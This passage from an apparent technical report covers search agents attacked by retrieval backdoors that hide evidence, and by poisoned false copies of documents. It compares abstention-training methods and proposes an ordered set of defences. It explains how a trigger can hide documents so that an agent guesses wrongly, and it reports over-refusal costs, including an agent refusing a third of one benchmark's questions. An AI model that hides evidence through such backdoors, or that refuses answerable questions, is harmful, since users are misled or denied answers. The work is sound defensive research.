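| Average | 55.2, 52.9 | 1.2, 19.2 | 55.9, 66.2 |

On average, wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell by 2.3 points. The agent avoided about seven wrong answers for each correct one it lost. The entire drop in correct answers came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent refused a third of the questions and correct answers fell by 8.3 points.

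One published run shows the intended behaviour. The agent had to find the total length of the highways in a particular city. It identified the city as Nanjing and found its road density but not the total length. It considered estimating the figure, then answered "not enough information".

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary questions and did not compare refusal rates with and without the evidence, so their results do not show how well the agent recognises missing evidence. When Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL model, it refused only 0.2% to 1.1% of questions in standard sets and hardly ever refused when they deleted the evidence. They allowed four searches by default, while the original researchers allowed up to 20 turns, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference in refusal rates. A deployer should measure the agent's abstention rate in its own system before relying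 on a published one.

### Limits of this training against a backdoor

AWA-RL could encourage an agent to answer questions even when a backdoor hides the evidence. Many questions are easy for an agent only because its retriever normally finds the relevant documents. If the success rate during training is 90% and γ is 0.2, the basic reward for abstaining is about 0.02 points. The agent therefore learns to answer such questions, and it may keep doing so when a trigger hides the documents. EchoSpec seems better suited to this problem because it removes evidence from questions the agent could otherwise answer.

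But what an agent learns from EchoSpec may depend on the kind of passages it saw in training. In Yang and colleagues' runs where eight false copies kept the Qwen agent from reaching the source, the agent abstained 30.6% of the time when the copies came from the same language model as in training, and 15.2% of the time when they came from a different one. An agent trained on plausible false claims may also respond differently to irrelevant passages such as recipes and tide tables.

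Training that resembled the attack more closely would use the filter test described earlier, which replaces supporting documents with unrelated passages. It should reward the agent for trying another search tool first, if it has one, and for abstaining only if that fails too. None of these researchers tried this.

### The order in which to add these measures

The cheap, reversible changes can come first. A checkpoint that is already under suspicion should go before any of them.

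1. Give the agent an explicit way to decline, such as answering "unknown". Then test a stricter system-prompt instruction not to guess, and count the correct answers it removes as well as the wrong ones. This is the most useful first step for models like Sonnet 5.5, which respond more to the system prompt than to a refusal.

2. Add keyword search as a second tool with its own index. It can recover documents that the dense retriever hides, whereas a refusal alone only replaces a wrong answer with no answer.

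3. Run a detector in the background without letting it block anything. It should read the passages and not rely on the retriever's scores. Use the agent's own queries to set the threshold, and record each refusal it would have made. Xu and colleagues recommend judging a retriever by whole searches and their costs, so the log should also include the number of rounds, the running time and the final answer.

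4. Let the detector refuse once its false-refusal rate is acceptable. The message should direct the agent to the second search tool before suggesting that it abstain.

5. Train the agent if it still guesses and the operator can change its parameters. EchoSpec's two stages took about two hours on four large GPUs, plus the work of preparing altered collections. Test the result with the evidence both present and absent.
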